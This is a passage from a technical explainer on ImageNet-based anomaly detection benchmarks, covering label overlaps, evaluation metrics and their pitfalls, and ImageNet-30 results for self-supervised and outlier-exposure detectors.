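# Anomaly detection benchmarks built on ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-22K, and the pitfalls of one-class splits

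## ImageNet, its class hierarchy, and how detection is scored

Image anomaly detection is the task of recognising images that show something outside a predefined set of normal things. ImageNet is a collection of about fourteen million photographs whose labels come from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Researchers build anomaly detection benchmarks from it by treating some or all of its classes as normal and adding images of other things. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the normal classes, and out-of-distribution (OOD), also called an outlier or anomaly, if it does not.

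### What a detector has to do

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains the task with a "not-hotdog detector", which treats hotdogs as normal and steak, rice, cats and dogs as anomalies. French and American hotdogs both count as normal, so the detector has to ignore the difference between them but still distinguish a hotdog from a steak. An ordinary classifier can't do this alone because it always returns an answer from a fixed list. A food classifier given a selfie, for example, returns the name of a food.

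A detector adds a number. For each image $x$ it computes a score $s(x)$, high for familiar images, and compares the score with a threshold $\tau$:

$$x \text{ is } \begin{cases}\text{ID} & \text{if } s(x)\ge\tau\\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } s(x)<\tau\end{cases}$$

Many detectors run on ImageNet are post-hoc, meaning they compute their scores from the outputs or internal features of an already trained classifier, without retraining it.

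Early tests mostly used small datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Good results on these datasets are weak evidence that a method can recognise unfamiliar things, partly because a detector can score well using pixel statistics alone. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the detector was a mixture of three Gaussian curves fitted to the raw pixel values of CIFAR-10, channel by channel. Its average precision was between 96.8% and 99.7% against four of five outlier sets, and 58.0% against the fifth, a set of scene photographs.

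The other reason is the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has only ten, such as trucks and frogs, and few pictures could belong to more than one. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that larger datasets contain many classes that look alike, which makes detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence less accurate. Salehi and colleagues report that the false positive rate on ImageNet-1K rises from 17.34% to 76.94% as the number of normal classes goes from 50 to 1,000. A ranking of methods on ten classes may therefore not carry over to larger datasets.

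### Three collections and four names

WordNet groups words that mean the same thing into synsets, one per concept ("church, church building" is one). Each ImageNet class is a synset. According to ImageNet's overview page, WordNet has more than 80,000 noun synsets, and ImageNet has pictures for roughly a quarter of that number. Deng and colleagues (2009) described an earlier, smaller version with 5,247 categories and about 600 images in each.

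"ImageNet" usually refers to the subset ImageNet-1K, the 1,000 classes of the ILSVRC recognition challenge. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how its images were collected and checked. For each synset, the team queried image search engines with its synonyms, with added words from parent synsets (so "whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw the candidate images with the synset's definition and judged whether each contained the object. The list of classes has stayed fixed since 2012, when the organisers replaced some classes with 90 dog breeds to make the task more fine-grained, and it now includes 120 breeds.

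| Collection | Classes | Images | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation, 100,000 test | official |
| ImageNet-21K, also ImageNet-22K | 21,841 | 14,197,122 | none |
| ImageNet-21K-P | 11,221 | 12,358,688 | 50 validation images per class |

The organisers never published the test labels, so researchers use the validation set, which has 50 images per class, as a test set. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) notes that it is still the usual in-distribution reference for outlier detection.

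The full collection has 21,841 classes, a number that is truncated to "21K" in some papers and rounded to "22K" in others. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) uses "21K" and mentions that other papers write "22K" for the same data. The data also changed in 2021, so a paper that says only "ImageNet-21K" could mean the version before or after the change. That year the maintainers removed synsets from the "person" branch that could cause harmful model behaviour. According to their notice on the ImageNet site (2021), they removed 2,702 synsets and left the 1,000 challenge classes unchanged. The copy of the resulting release on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face has 19,167 classes, which is 2,674 fewer than before.

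Ridnik and colleagues made ImageNet-21K-P (P for "processed") by cleaning the full ImageNet collection, in which some classes hold fewer than ten images. They dropped every class with fewer than 500 images, which removed almost half the classes but only 13% of the images. They also added a validation split, which the full collection lacks, so ImageNet-21K-P is the practical choice for using the whole of ImageNet as the normal set.

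### Parents, children and siblings

WordNet orders its synsets by the relation "is a kind of". Two chains that Ridnik and colleagues spell out, one for swans and one for cows, join into a small branch:

```
animal
└── vertebrate
    ├── bird
    │   └── aquatic bird
    │       └── swan
    └── mammal
        └── placental
            └── cow
```

Vertebrate is the parent of bird and mammal, which are siblings. A class's ancestors are all the classes above it. In the full collection, each image has only one label, which can come from any level of the tree. Ridnik and colleagues show two pictures of cows, one labelled "cow" and the other "animal". If a benchmark made "cow" normal and "animal" anomalous, the second picture would count as an anomaly even though it also shows a cow.

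No synset in ImageNet-1K is recorded in WordNet as an ancestor of another, but WordNet misses some of these relations. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that "bathtub" and "tub" are separate classes although a bathtub is a tub, and that there is a "tusker" class alongside the Indian and African elephant classes.

Two synsets can also end up with images of the same object. The clearest case is "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but a web search for the word returns sunglasses. A worker who sees one definition and one image, with no alternative labels, has little reason to reject the image, so ImageNet-1K has two classes of sunglasses. "Laptop" and "notebook" also overlap, because the words have come to mean much the same thing. *Are we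 done with ImageNet?* (2020) counts both pairs among the "essentially duplicate" classes, along with "missile" and "projectile, missile".

Kisel and colleagues measured the confusion with OpenCLIP, an open model that matches images to text. It assigned 35.8% of the training images labelled "laptop" to "laptop" and 44.6% to "notebook". It assigned 57.2% of the images labelled "tiger cat", which should show striped house cats, to "tabby" and 23.8% to "tiger". Some of these assignments are the model's errors, but Kisel and colleagues trust the 23.8% as an estimate of how many "tiger cat" images show actual tigers. They found 151 classes with problems of this general kind, in 48 groups, including pairs that merely appear together, such as "microphone" and "stage".

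Estimates of ImageNet's label quality depend on what is counted as an error. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found 5 errors, a precision of 99.7%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation set with trained annotators and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. In their new labels, 33.3% of the images show objects from several ImageNet-1K classes, and 3.8% show objects from none. Much of the gap presumably arises because the two checks used different images and very different standards (the later one rewrote class definitions where the names did not fit the pictures). The later figures matter more for anomaly detection, because a detector shown a notebook computer among "normal" laptops has no basis for flagging it, even though the benchmark counts it as an anomaly. If one of the two sunglasses classes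 were normal and the other anomalous, even an ideal detector would perform at about chance level.

### Three ways to set up the test

| Protocol | Normal | Anomalous at test time | Share of normal images, ten balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-rest | one class | all other classes of the same dataset | 10% |
| Leave-one-class-out | all classes but one | the held-out class | 90% |
| Many-class ID set | every class of the dataset | images from elsewhere | the designer's choice |

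In a one-versus-rest split, the experimenter trains on a single class, tests on all classes, and usually repeats this with each class in turn and averages the results. Because the detector gets no labels that would let it learn what distinguishes the normal class, a network can satisfy its training objective by mapping every image, including anomalies, to the same point. Salehi and colleagues report that this happens to Deep SVDD, a well-known one-class method, when training runs for many epochs. They also object that one class has only a few typical appearances and so poorly represents most real settings, where normal data is more varied.

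Leave-one-class-out reverses the one-class protocol by treating every class but one as normal. The normal data is then broad and the anomaly narrow, and the held-out class may well be very similar to one of the normal classes. Salehi and colleagues treat both protocols as cases of one scheme in which $K$ of a dataset's $N$ classes are normal, with $K=1$ for one-class and $K=N-1$ for leave-one-class-out.

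With a many-class ID set, all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K might be normal, and the outliers come from another collection or from ImageNet-21K classes outside the thousand. Post-hoc scores dominate here because a classifier trained on the ID labels is available. The main weakness is now in the outliers, which need checking because some may show ID objects, a fault called ID contamination. Pictures from a different source may also differ in ways unrelated to their content.

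That last worry needs a distinction. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, write the training distribution as $P_{tr}$ and the test distribution as $P_{te}$. Semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, so that no ID label is correct. The sets of labels in training and test then have nothing in common:

$$Y_{tr}\cap Y_{te}=\emptyset$$

Covariate shift is a change in how the image looks while its ID label stays correct:

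$$P_{tr}(x)\neq P_{te}(x),\qquad P_{tr}(y\mid x)=P_{te}(y\mid x)$$

A pencil sketch of an ostrich is a covariate shift for an ImageNet-1K classifier, because "ostrich" is still the right label. A sharp web photograph of a capacitor is a semantic shift, because none of the thousand labels fits. A detector of new classes should accept the sketch and flag the capacitor. Splitting the classes of a single dataset keeps covariate shift fairly small. Outliers from other datasets often combine both shifts, so a high score doesn't show which one the detector responded to.

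### Two scores

The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). A classifier with $K$ classes produces one raw number per class, the logits $z_1(x),\dots,z_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the score is the largest:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j(x)}}$$

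MSP is based on the idea that classifiers tend to be less confident on images from unknown classes. With $K=1$ the fraction is always 1, so MSP is useless for a plain one-versus-rest split.

MSP can also be low for a familiar image when two classes fit it equally well. Suppose one of 1,000 logits is 10 and the rest are 0. Then MSP is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+999)\approx 0.96$. If the image shows a portable computer, and "laptop" and "notebook" both get a logit of 10, MSP drops to $e^{10}/(2e^{10}+998)\approx 0.49$, although the image is just as familiar. Hendrycks and colleagues identified this problem and proposed MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit as the score and gives 10 in both cases.

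The Mahalanobis score ignores the classifier's final answer and looks at its features, usually the vector $h(x)$ that the network computes just before the logits. It comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). First one averages the features of the $N_c$ training images in each class $c$, and then one measures how the features of all $N$ training images scatter around their own class averages:

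$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h(x_i),\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

A new image gets the negative squared distance to the nearest class average:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\max_c\;-\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales the distance by how much normal images vary. A gap of 2 adds $2^2/4=1$ to the squared distance if the feature has variance 4 among normal images, and 4 if it has variance 1. The original method also shifts the input slightly towards the nearest class and combines scores from several layers. A simpler version uses one layer and leaves the input unchanged.

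All classes share one $\Sigma$. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) attributes this to numerical problems when a class has too few examples. This applies to ImageNet-1K, where a class has at most 1,300 training images, while a ResNet-50, a common classifier, has 2,048 features at that layer. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than it has dimensions has no inverse, so the formula could not be computed. Pooling 1.28 million images solves this but assumes that the features of every class, from dog breeds to bathtubs, scatter in the same way.

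### Ten images through three metrics

Take six ID images and four outliers, with a familiarity score for each, sorted from most to least familiar.

| Rank | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | ID |
| 2 | 0.95 | ID |
| 3 | 0.91 | OOD |
| 4 | 0.88 | ID |
| 5 | 0.80 | ID |
| 6 | 0.72 | ID |
| 7 | 0.60 | OOD |
| 8 | 0.45 | ID |
| 9 | 0.40 | OOD |
| 10 | 0.20 | OOD |

**AUROC** is the probability that a random outlier ranks as more anomalous than a random ID image, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. The outlier at 0.91 has two ID images above it, the one at 0.60 has five, and the last two have all six. That makes 19 correct pairs out of $6\times4=24$, so AUROC is $19/24\approx79.2\%$. Random scores would give 50%.

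**FPR95** is the share of OOD images accepted as ID at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With six ID images, reaching 95% means accepting all six, which requires a threshold of 0.45. Two of the four outliers, scoring 0.91 and 0.60, are above that threshold, so FPR95 is 50%.

That result depended on the single ID image at 0.45. If it had scored 0.70, FPR95 would have been 25%. On the ImageNet-1K validation set, 2,500 of the 50,000 images may fall below the threshold. But if Volkov and colleagues are right, about 1,900 of the validation images contain no ImageNet-1K object. A good detector gives these images low scores, which uses up most of the 2,500, pushes the threshold down and lets more true outliers in. A detector's FPR95 can therefore get worse because it scores mislabelled images correctly. AUROC has the same flaw to a lesser degree, since it averages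 over all pairs of ID and outlier images.

**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected images that are truly positive, recall the share of positives selected so far. One goes down the ranking, notes the precision each time a positive turns up, and averages (this is average precision, the usual way to compute the area). With ID images as the positives:

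$$\tfrac{1}{6}\left(\tfrac11+\tfrac22+\tfrac34+\tfrac45+\tfrac56+\tfrac68\right)\approx 85.6\%$$

Counting outliers as the positives, one starts from the bottom of the table:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac11+\tfrac22+\tfrac34+\tfrac48\right)\approx 81.3\%$$

These are called AUPR-In and AUPR-Out. Their chance levels differ, at 60% and 40% here, because a random ranking has an AUPR equal to the share of positives in the test. AUPR also depends on the ratio of inliers to outliers. If each outlier appears ten times, making 40 in total, AUROC and FPR95 stay the same, but AUPR-In falls from 85.6% to 51.3% even though the detector is unchanged. An AUPR from a one-versus-rest split with 90% anomalies is therefore not comparable with one from a test where anomalies are rare.

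Papers also disagree on which class is positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts ID images as positive, as do both works by Yang and co-authors. Hendrycks and colleagues define AUROC as the probability that the anomaly gets the higher score, which makes the anomaly the positive class. AUROC stays the same if one swaps the classes and reverses the score, but FPR95 does not. With outliers as positives, FPR95 becomes the share of ID images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers. In the table, catching all four outliers means flagging every image that scores 0.91 or lower, including four of the six ID images. This gives an FPR95 of 66.7%, compared with 50% when ID images are the positives.

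An AUPR column is hard to interpret without the positive class or the chance level. The 2016 paper that introduced MSP reports AUPR with each class treated as positive in turn, next to the value a random detector would get.

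## ImageNet-30: one class as normal, twenty-nine as anomalies

ImageNet-30 is the usual one-versus-rest benchmark made from ImageNet, in which each of 30 ImageNet-1K classes serves in turn as the normal class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, after one of their detectors had nearly solved the same test on CIFAR-10 with a mean AUROC of 95.6%. Their best result on ImageNet-30 was 85.7%. Two years later, an ordinary classifier trained on the normal class and a collection of other photographs reached 97.7%. This rapid rise may be due as much to the test as to better detectors.

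### The thirty classes

Hendrycks and colleagues picked classes with "no obvious overlap", and gave "bee" and "honeycomb" as an example of a pair to avoid. They seem to have relied on judgement, since they report no measure of similarity.

| Kind | Classes |
|---|---|
| Animals | stingray, dragonfly, American alligator |
| Vehicles | tank, snowmobile, schooner, forklift, ambulance, airliner |
| Buildings and landscape | volcano, mosque, barn |
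| Food and plants | strawberry, hotdog, acorn |
| Musical instruments | grand piano, banjo |
| Other objects | toaster, soccer ball, pillow, nail, goblet, bikini, revolver, dumbbell, hourglass, digital clock, parking meter, manhole cover, rotary dial telephone |

The thirty classes include none of ImageNet-1K's dog breeds and no near-duplicate pair like "sunglasses" and "sunglass", so a good detector could in principle score close to 100%. The drawback is that few of the classes look alike.

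Each class has 1,300 training images and 100 test images. Half of the test images come from ImageNet's validation set, and Hendrycks and colleagues collected the other half. They trained 30 networks, each on a single class. Every network then scored 100 normal images and 2,900 anomalies, and the benchmark result is the average of the 30 AUROCs. With that ratio, a random detector would have an AUPR-Out of 96.7%, so AUROC is easier to interpret.

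### Scoring an image by its rotations

A single class offers no labels for an ordinary classifier to learn from, so the network needs some other task. Hendrycks and colleagues made one out of the images themselves, which is the idea of self-supervised learning. The simplest version, RotNet, turns each training image by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and trains a network to predict the angle. To score a new image $x$, one turns it all four ways and adds up the probabilities that the network gives to the correct angles:

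$$s_{\text{rot}}(x)=\sum_{r\in\{0^\circ,90^\circ,180^\circ,270^\circ\}}p\big(r\mid R_r(x)\big)$$

Here $R_r(x)$ is the image rotated by $r$. The sum lies between 0 and 4, and uniform guessing gives 1. Suppose ambulances are the normal class. The network can learn to tell which way is up from the wheels and windscreen, so a new ambulance might score 3.8. A strawberry has neither, so its score should be closer to 1.

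This will not work equally well for every class. A forklift also has its wheels at the bottom, so the network trained on ambulances may do quite well on it. A manhole cover seen from above looks almost the same in any orientation, so a network trained on manhole covers has little to learn.

The full method therefore adds more tasks. In the CIFAR-10 version, Hendrycks and colleagues also shifted each image by 0 or ±8 pixels vertically and horizontally. That makes $4\times3\times3=36$ versions of an image. The network has three outputs, one each for the rotation $r$, the vertical shift $v$ and the horizontal shift $h$, and the score adds up all the correct answers:

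$$s(x)=\sum_{r}\sum_{v}\sum_{h}\Big[p_{\text{rot}}\big(r\mid G(x)\big)+p_{\text{vert}}\big(v\mid G(x)\big)+p_{\text{horiz}}\big(h\mid G(x)\big)\Big]$$

$G$ stands for the combined rotation and shifts, and the largest possible sum is 108. For the larger ImageNet images, the method adds a fourth task, predicting whether the image has been resized. It also adds self-attention, a network component that compares distant parts of an image.

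On ImageNet-30, rotation alone gave a mean AUROC of 65.3%. Adding shifts raised it to 77.9%, adding self-attention instead raised it to 81.6%, and adding both raised it to 84.8%. Adding the resizing task as well raised it to 85.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that a different network design could raise the score from 65.3% to 77.5%, about as much as the shifts did. Small differences between papers that use different networks are therefore weak evidence about the detection methods.

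### CSI and its successors

The next large gain came from contrastive learning. A contrastive method makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to give these copies similar feature vectors and different pictures dissimilar ones. Rotation is a poor alteration for this purpose because treating a rotated picture as equivalent to the original can hurt classification.

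Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) turned this drawback to use in *CSI*, short for "contrasting shifted instances". Their method treats a rotated copy as a different picture and pushes it away from the original, as if it were an anomaly. A second output predicts the rotation, as in RotNet. The basic score compares the feature vector $z(x)$ of a new image with those of the training images $x_m$:

$$s_{\text{con}}(x)=\max_m\,\cos\big(z(x_m),z(x)\big)\cdot\lVert z(x)\rVert$$

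The cosine is high if the image resembles at least one training image. The length of the vector helps because contrastive training tends to lengthen the vectors of normal images. CSI takes a weighted sum of this score over the four rotations, then adds a term for how well the network recognises the rotations. It reached 91.6% on ImageNet-30 with a ResNet-18 and one training run per class.

Later methods have not clearly improved on that. In *Anomaly Detection by Context Contrasting*, Ryser, Sutter and colleagues (2024) object that CSI's rotated copies are a guess about what anomalies look like. Their method, Con2, applies one reversible change to each image, such as inverting the colours or flipping it upside down. It trains the network to put originals and changed copies in two separate clusters, with the images arranged the same way in each. Con2 scored 90.7% on ImageNet-30, compared with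 92.3% for CSI when Ryser and colleagues reran it with three runs per class. UniCon-HA, a 2023 method that also uses rotated copies as artificial anomalies, scored 85.5%, and plain contrastive learning with a nearest-neighbour score got 74.7%.

Ryser and colleagues also ran these methods on two sets of medical images. On skin lesions, with benign ones as the normal class and malignant ones as the anomaly, CSI scored 92.3%, UniCon-HA 91.1% and plain contrastive learning 72.9%. These three ranked in the same order on ImageNet-30, where CSI led, but here the best version of Con2 scored slightly higher than CSI, at 93.3%. On chest X-rays, with healthy lungs as the normal class and pneumonia as the anomaly, the order of the three reversed. Plain contrastive learning scored 91.0%, UniCon-HA 86.4% and CSI 73.9%, the lowest of the trained methods, while the best version of Con2 reached 93.9%. A high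 score on ImageNet-30 therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will do well on specialised images.

### Training with outliers from ImageNet-22K

None of these detectors is given a real anomaly before the test. Outlier exposure instead adds auxiliary images from outside the normal class to the training data. For ImageNet-30, Hendrycks and colleagues took these images from ImageNet-22K after removing the ImageNet-1K classes. This left roughly 20,800 classes, none with the same name as any of the 29 anomaly classes in the test.

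They trained a network to separate the normal class from these outliers using the focal loss, a variant of the standard classification loss that gives more weight to hard examples. It scored 56.1%, barely above chance and far below their rotation method. They concluded that self-supervised detectors beat supervised ones on this benchmark by a large margin.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) overturned that conclusion in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*. They used the same 30 classes, source of outliers and type of network, and compared two main ways of training the network. One was to train it as a plain binary classifier, which computes a probability $p(x)$ that an image is normal. The loss is $-\log p(x)$ for a normal image and $-\log(1-p(x))$ for an outlier.

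The other was hypersphere classification. It keeps the same loss but computes the probability from the distance between the image's feature vector $\phi(x)$ and the origin, $p(x)=\exp(-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2)$. With $y_i=1$ for normal images and $y_i=0$ for outliers, the loss over $n$ images becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2-(1-y_i)\log\!\big(1-e^{-\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}\big)\Big]$$

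A normal image at a squared distance of 0.1 has a loss of 0.1. An outlier at the same distance has a loss of about 2.35, and one at a squared distance of 3 has a loss of 0.05. Training therefore moves normal images towards the origin and outliers away from it. In the experiments, Ruff and colleagues replaced the squared distance with $\sqrt{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2+1}-1$, which worked better. Without outliers, only the first term remains, and the method reduces to Deep SVDD with its centre at the origin.

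In theory, the hypersphere should be safer because it accepts only points inside a ball around the origin. A plain classifier divides the feature space with a flat boundary and treats everything on the normal side as normal, however far it lies from any normal training image, so an unfamiliar kind of anomaly could easily be accepted. This is why many researchers had assumed that a few known outliers can't represent all possible anomalies, and that anomaly detection needs a compact description of the normal class.

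The results didn't bear this out. The plain classifier reached 97.7% and the hypersphere 97.3%, both averaged over ten runs per class.

| Detector | Outliers in training | Mean AUROC on ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | none | 61.1% |
| Rotation only | none | 65.3% |
| Rotation, shifts, self-attention and resizing | none | 85.7% |
| Con2, colour inversion | none | 90.7% |
| CSI, original and repeated runs | none | 91.6%, 92.3% |
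| Focal-loss classifier, 2019 | ImageNet-22K | 56.1% |
| Deep SAD, an earlier extension of Deep SVDD | ImageNet-22K | 96.7% |
| Hypersphere classifier | ImageNet-22K | 97.3% |
| Focal-loss classifier, 2021 | ImageNet-22K | 97.5% |
| Plain classifier | ImageNet-22K | 97.7% |

The two focal-loss rows differ by 41.4 points, although the method is nominally the same and the outliers come from the same source. Ruff and colleagues could not find out why, because the code for the 2019 experiment was not public. They trained on batches of 128 normal images and 128 outliers, and suggest that Hendrycks and colleagues may not have balanced the two within each batch. Whatever the cause, the 56.1% result is poor evidence against outlier exposure.

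The comparison of 97.7% with 85.7% also needs a correction. Ruff and colleagues list the 85.7% among methods that use outliers, as does *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the same work. But in the original results, the rotation method scored 85.7% with the resizing task and no outliers, and Tack and colleagues also treat the figure that way. The 12-point gap is therefore between a classifier trained on outliers and a detector trained without them. The classifier's lead over CSI, which also used no outliers, is about 5 or 6 points.

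The plain classifier's scores range from 92.2% for toasters to 99.9% for ambulances. The published per-class figures look odd, so comparing the methods class by class may not be reliable.

Across the classes, the focal-loss classifier's scores vary with Deep SAD's, and the plain classifier's vary with the hypersphere's, although the similarity of their losses suggests the two classifiers should be the most alike. On volcanoes, the two classifiers differ by almost 8 points, at 91.6% and 99.4%. A mix-up in the order of the classes would explain the pattern, so the averages are safer to rely on than most single-class comparisons.

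### From 64 outliers to one

Ruff and colleagues then reduced the number of outliers and found that the plain classifier already beat the 2019 score of 85.7% with only 64 random images from the auxiliary set. Liznerski and colleagues put the number needed at about 256, mainly because the score to beat had risen to CSI's 91.6%. They also found that the older intuition holds below about 32 outliers, where the hypersphere does better than the plain classifier, but that the order reverses above that number.

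Ruff and colleagues proposed that so few images are enough because a photograph holds information at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout, so each outlier supplies many examples of what is not normal. To test this, they blurred the 64 training outliers by increasing amounts. Detection performance on ImageNet-30 dropped quickly even with slight blurring, and with strong blurring the hypersphere method outperformed the plain classifier.

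The result of that experiment has another possible explanation. If the outliers are blurred and the normal images are sharp, a network can separate them by sharpness alone. It would then accept the test anomalies as normal, because they are all sharp, and the score would fall whether or not fine detail matters.

While searching for the single most useful outlier, Liznerski and colleagues later ran a version without this flaw, filtering every image, normal or anomalous, in both training and testing. The hypersphere method with one well-chosen outlier reached 79.3% without a filter, 77.2% with a filter that removed fine detail, and 75.0% with one that removed coarse structure. For an image 224 pixels wide, the filter that removes fine detail keeps only about 4 by 4 of the 224 by 224 frequency components, which leaves little more than blurred colour. Much of what a single outlier contributes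 on this benchmark evidently doesn't require a recognisable object in the picture.

Liznerski and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find the outliers that gave the 79.3%. It started from 64 random candidates and replaced them over 50 rounds with images similar to the more successful ones. To rate a candidate, they trained a network on the normal class plus that one image and measured its AUROC on the test set. This can take more than 3,000 ratings per normal class, so they used only the first ten classes as normal, each tested against the other 29. The result shows that a very useful outlier exists, but someone without the test anomalies would have no way to pick it. A purely random search of the same kind found outliers just as good, averaging 79.5%.

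The same search can also find the worst outlier. With that outlier, the hypersphere fell to 39.2% and the plain classifier to 26.3%, far below chance. The worst outliers often had colours similar to those of the normal class. A network trained to reject such an image may well learn to reject the normal class's own colours.

Variety among the outliers matters less than one might expect, though Ruff and colleagues tested this on smaller images and not on ImageNet-30. They used CIFAR-10 classes as normal and drew the outliers from a varying number of classes in CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 other classes. More classes helped, but a single one already gave good results. For example, a network trained only to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting everything that is not an automobile. In a similar test with handwritten digits as normal and letters as outliers, the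 hypersphere beat the plain classifier at any number of outlier classes.

### Close relatives or easy classes

Two things could explain the high scores with outliers. The first is leakage, because the network may have trained on near-copies of the test anomalies. Removing the ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-22K by name leaves related classes behind. For example, removing "American alligator" leaves its WordNet sibling, "Chinese alligator", and their parent, "alligator". Each ImageNet-22K image also has only one label, so a picture of an American alligator may be labeled "reptile" and stay in the outlier set. The second possible explanation is that the 30 classes are so distinct that almost any set of outliers would work.

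If each of the 29 anomalous classes has ten close relatives among the 20,800 auxiliary classes, and all classes are about the same size, relatives make up roughly 1.4% of the auxiliary images. A random draw of 64 then contains about 0.9 of them on average. Leakage from about one related image can hardly explain a mean AUROC above 85.7%. The single-outlier result also suggests that leakage has a limited effect, because one image can be a close relative of very few of the anomalies.

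With the full auxiliary set, training for 150 epochs with as many outliers as normal images uses about 195,000 outliers, of which some 2,700 would be relatives under the same assumptions. These relatives could well contribute to the rise from the 64-outlier result to 97.7%. Leakage can also lower the score. When the American alligator is the normal class, using pictures of other alligators as outliers trains the network to reject images it should accept.

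Results on harder datasets support the view that the ImageNet-30 classes are easy. Liznerski and colleagues tested the plain classifier with ImageNet-22K outliers on a collection of 200 bird species, one species against the other 199, and it scored 84.1%. It scored 73.3% on a set of 47 textures. Part of the drop may come from the smaller training sets, which have 30 images per bird species and 40 per texture instead of 1,300. Photographs of unrelated objects evidently help little in detecting manufacturing defects such as scratches and damaged screws. On MVTec-AD, a dataset of such defects, the classifier scored 66%, compared with about 99% for a specialised method.

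Results also depend on how varied the normal data is. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the split on ImageNet-30, with 29 classes normal and one anomalous, the detectors needed more outliers to perform well. Ahmed and Courville object to one-versus-rest tests partly for this reason.

So the few-outlier experiments largely settle that a classifier could beat the 2019 record without leakage, because the classes are easy to tell apart. A badly chosen outlier, however, makes the detector worse than chance. It is still unknown how much leakage adds to the 97.7%. One could measure this by removing the parents, children and siblings of the 29 anomalous classes from the auxiliary set, retraining, and comparing the result with removing equally many classes at random. Nobody appears to have published this test for ImageNet-30.

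The closest measurement is in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), which tests detectors with many normal classes. It compares several auxiliary sets and finds that outlier exposure works less well the further the auxiliary images lie from the test outliers in feature space. Auxiliary images closely related to the anomalies may therefore affect results on ImageNet-30, but the size of the effect can't be estimated from this finding.

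A detector trained on outliers may also learn to recognise the dataset they came from. Lee and Kang (2026) measured this in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, with all of ImageNet-1K as the normal set. They fitted a simple linear detector to the features of 11 existing classifiers. Its mean AUROC was 98.9% when they trained it on half of an outlier dataset and tested it on the other half, but 91.7% when they trained it only on other outlier datasets. A score that uses no outliers reached 89.1%, so about three quarters of the apparent gain over that score disappeared.

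This cannot inflate the ImageNet-30 results in the same way, because the normal images and the test anomalies both come from ImageNet-1K. A network that had learned only to tell ImageNet-1K from the rest of ImageNet-22K would classify the anomalies as normal and score near chance. Lee and Kang's result is relevant to how a detector trained with ImageNet-22K outliers would perform on anomalies from other sources, which the 29 remaining classes cannot test. ImageNet-30 also cannot separate the best current models, since CLIP, pretrained on 400 million captioned images, scores 99.88% on it without further training.

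## Splitting ImageNet's own classes into normal and anomalous

ImageNet-30 is easy partly because Hendrycks and colleagues kept similar classes out of it. Using all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, with one class normal and the other 999 anomalous, would make the test harder, but the validation set has only 50 images per class, and many classes overlap.

### Fifty normal images against 49,950 anomalies

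Each run of this test has 50 normal images and 49,950 anomalies. The imbalance hurts FPR95 most. Since 95% of 50 is 47.5, the threshold can accept 47 normal images (94%) or 48 (96%), but not exactly 95%. The third-lowest normal score sets the threshold if it accepts 48, and the fourth-lowest if it accepts 47. If 2,000 anomalies score between those two, accepting 47 instead of 48 changes FPR95 by 4 points.

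The threshold is also a poor estimate of the one that would accept 95% of the whole class. When set on 50 randomly drawn images, it has a 95% chance of accepting between 86% and 99% of further images from that class. Mislabelled images distort the threshold here too. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* counts 2,597 validation images that annotators could not assign to any class, an average of 2.6 per class.

AUROC needs no threshold, but nearly all of its sampling error comes from the same 50 images. For each normal image, let $a_i$ be the share of anomalies that rank as more anomalous than it. For each anomaly, let $b_j$ be the share of normal images that rank as less anomalous. AUROC is the average of either quantity, and its variance is approximately

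$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{AUROC})\approx\frac{\sigma_a^2}{50}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{49{,}950}$$

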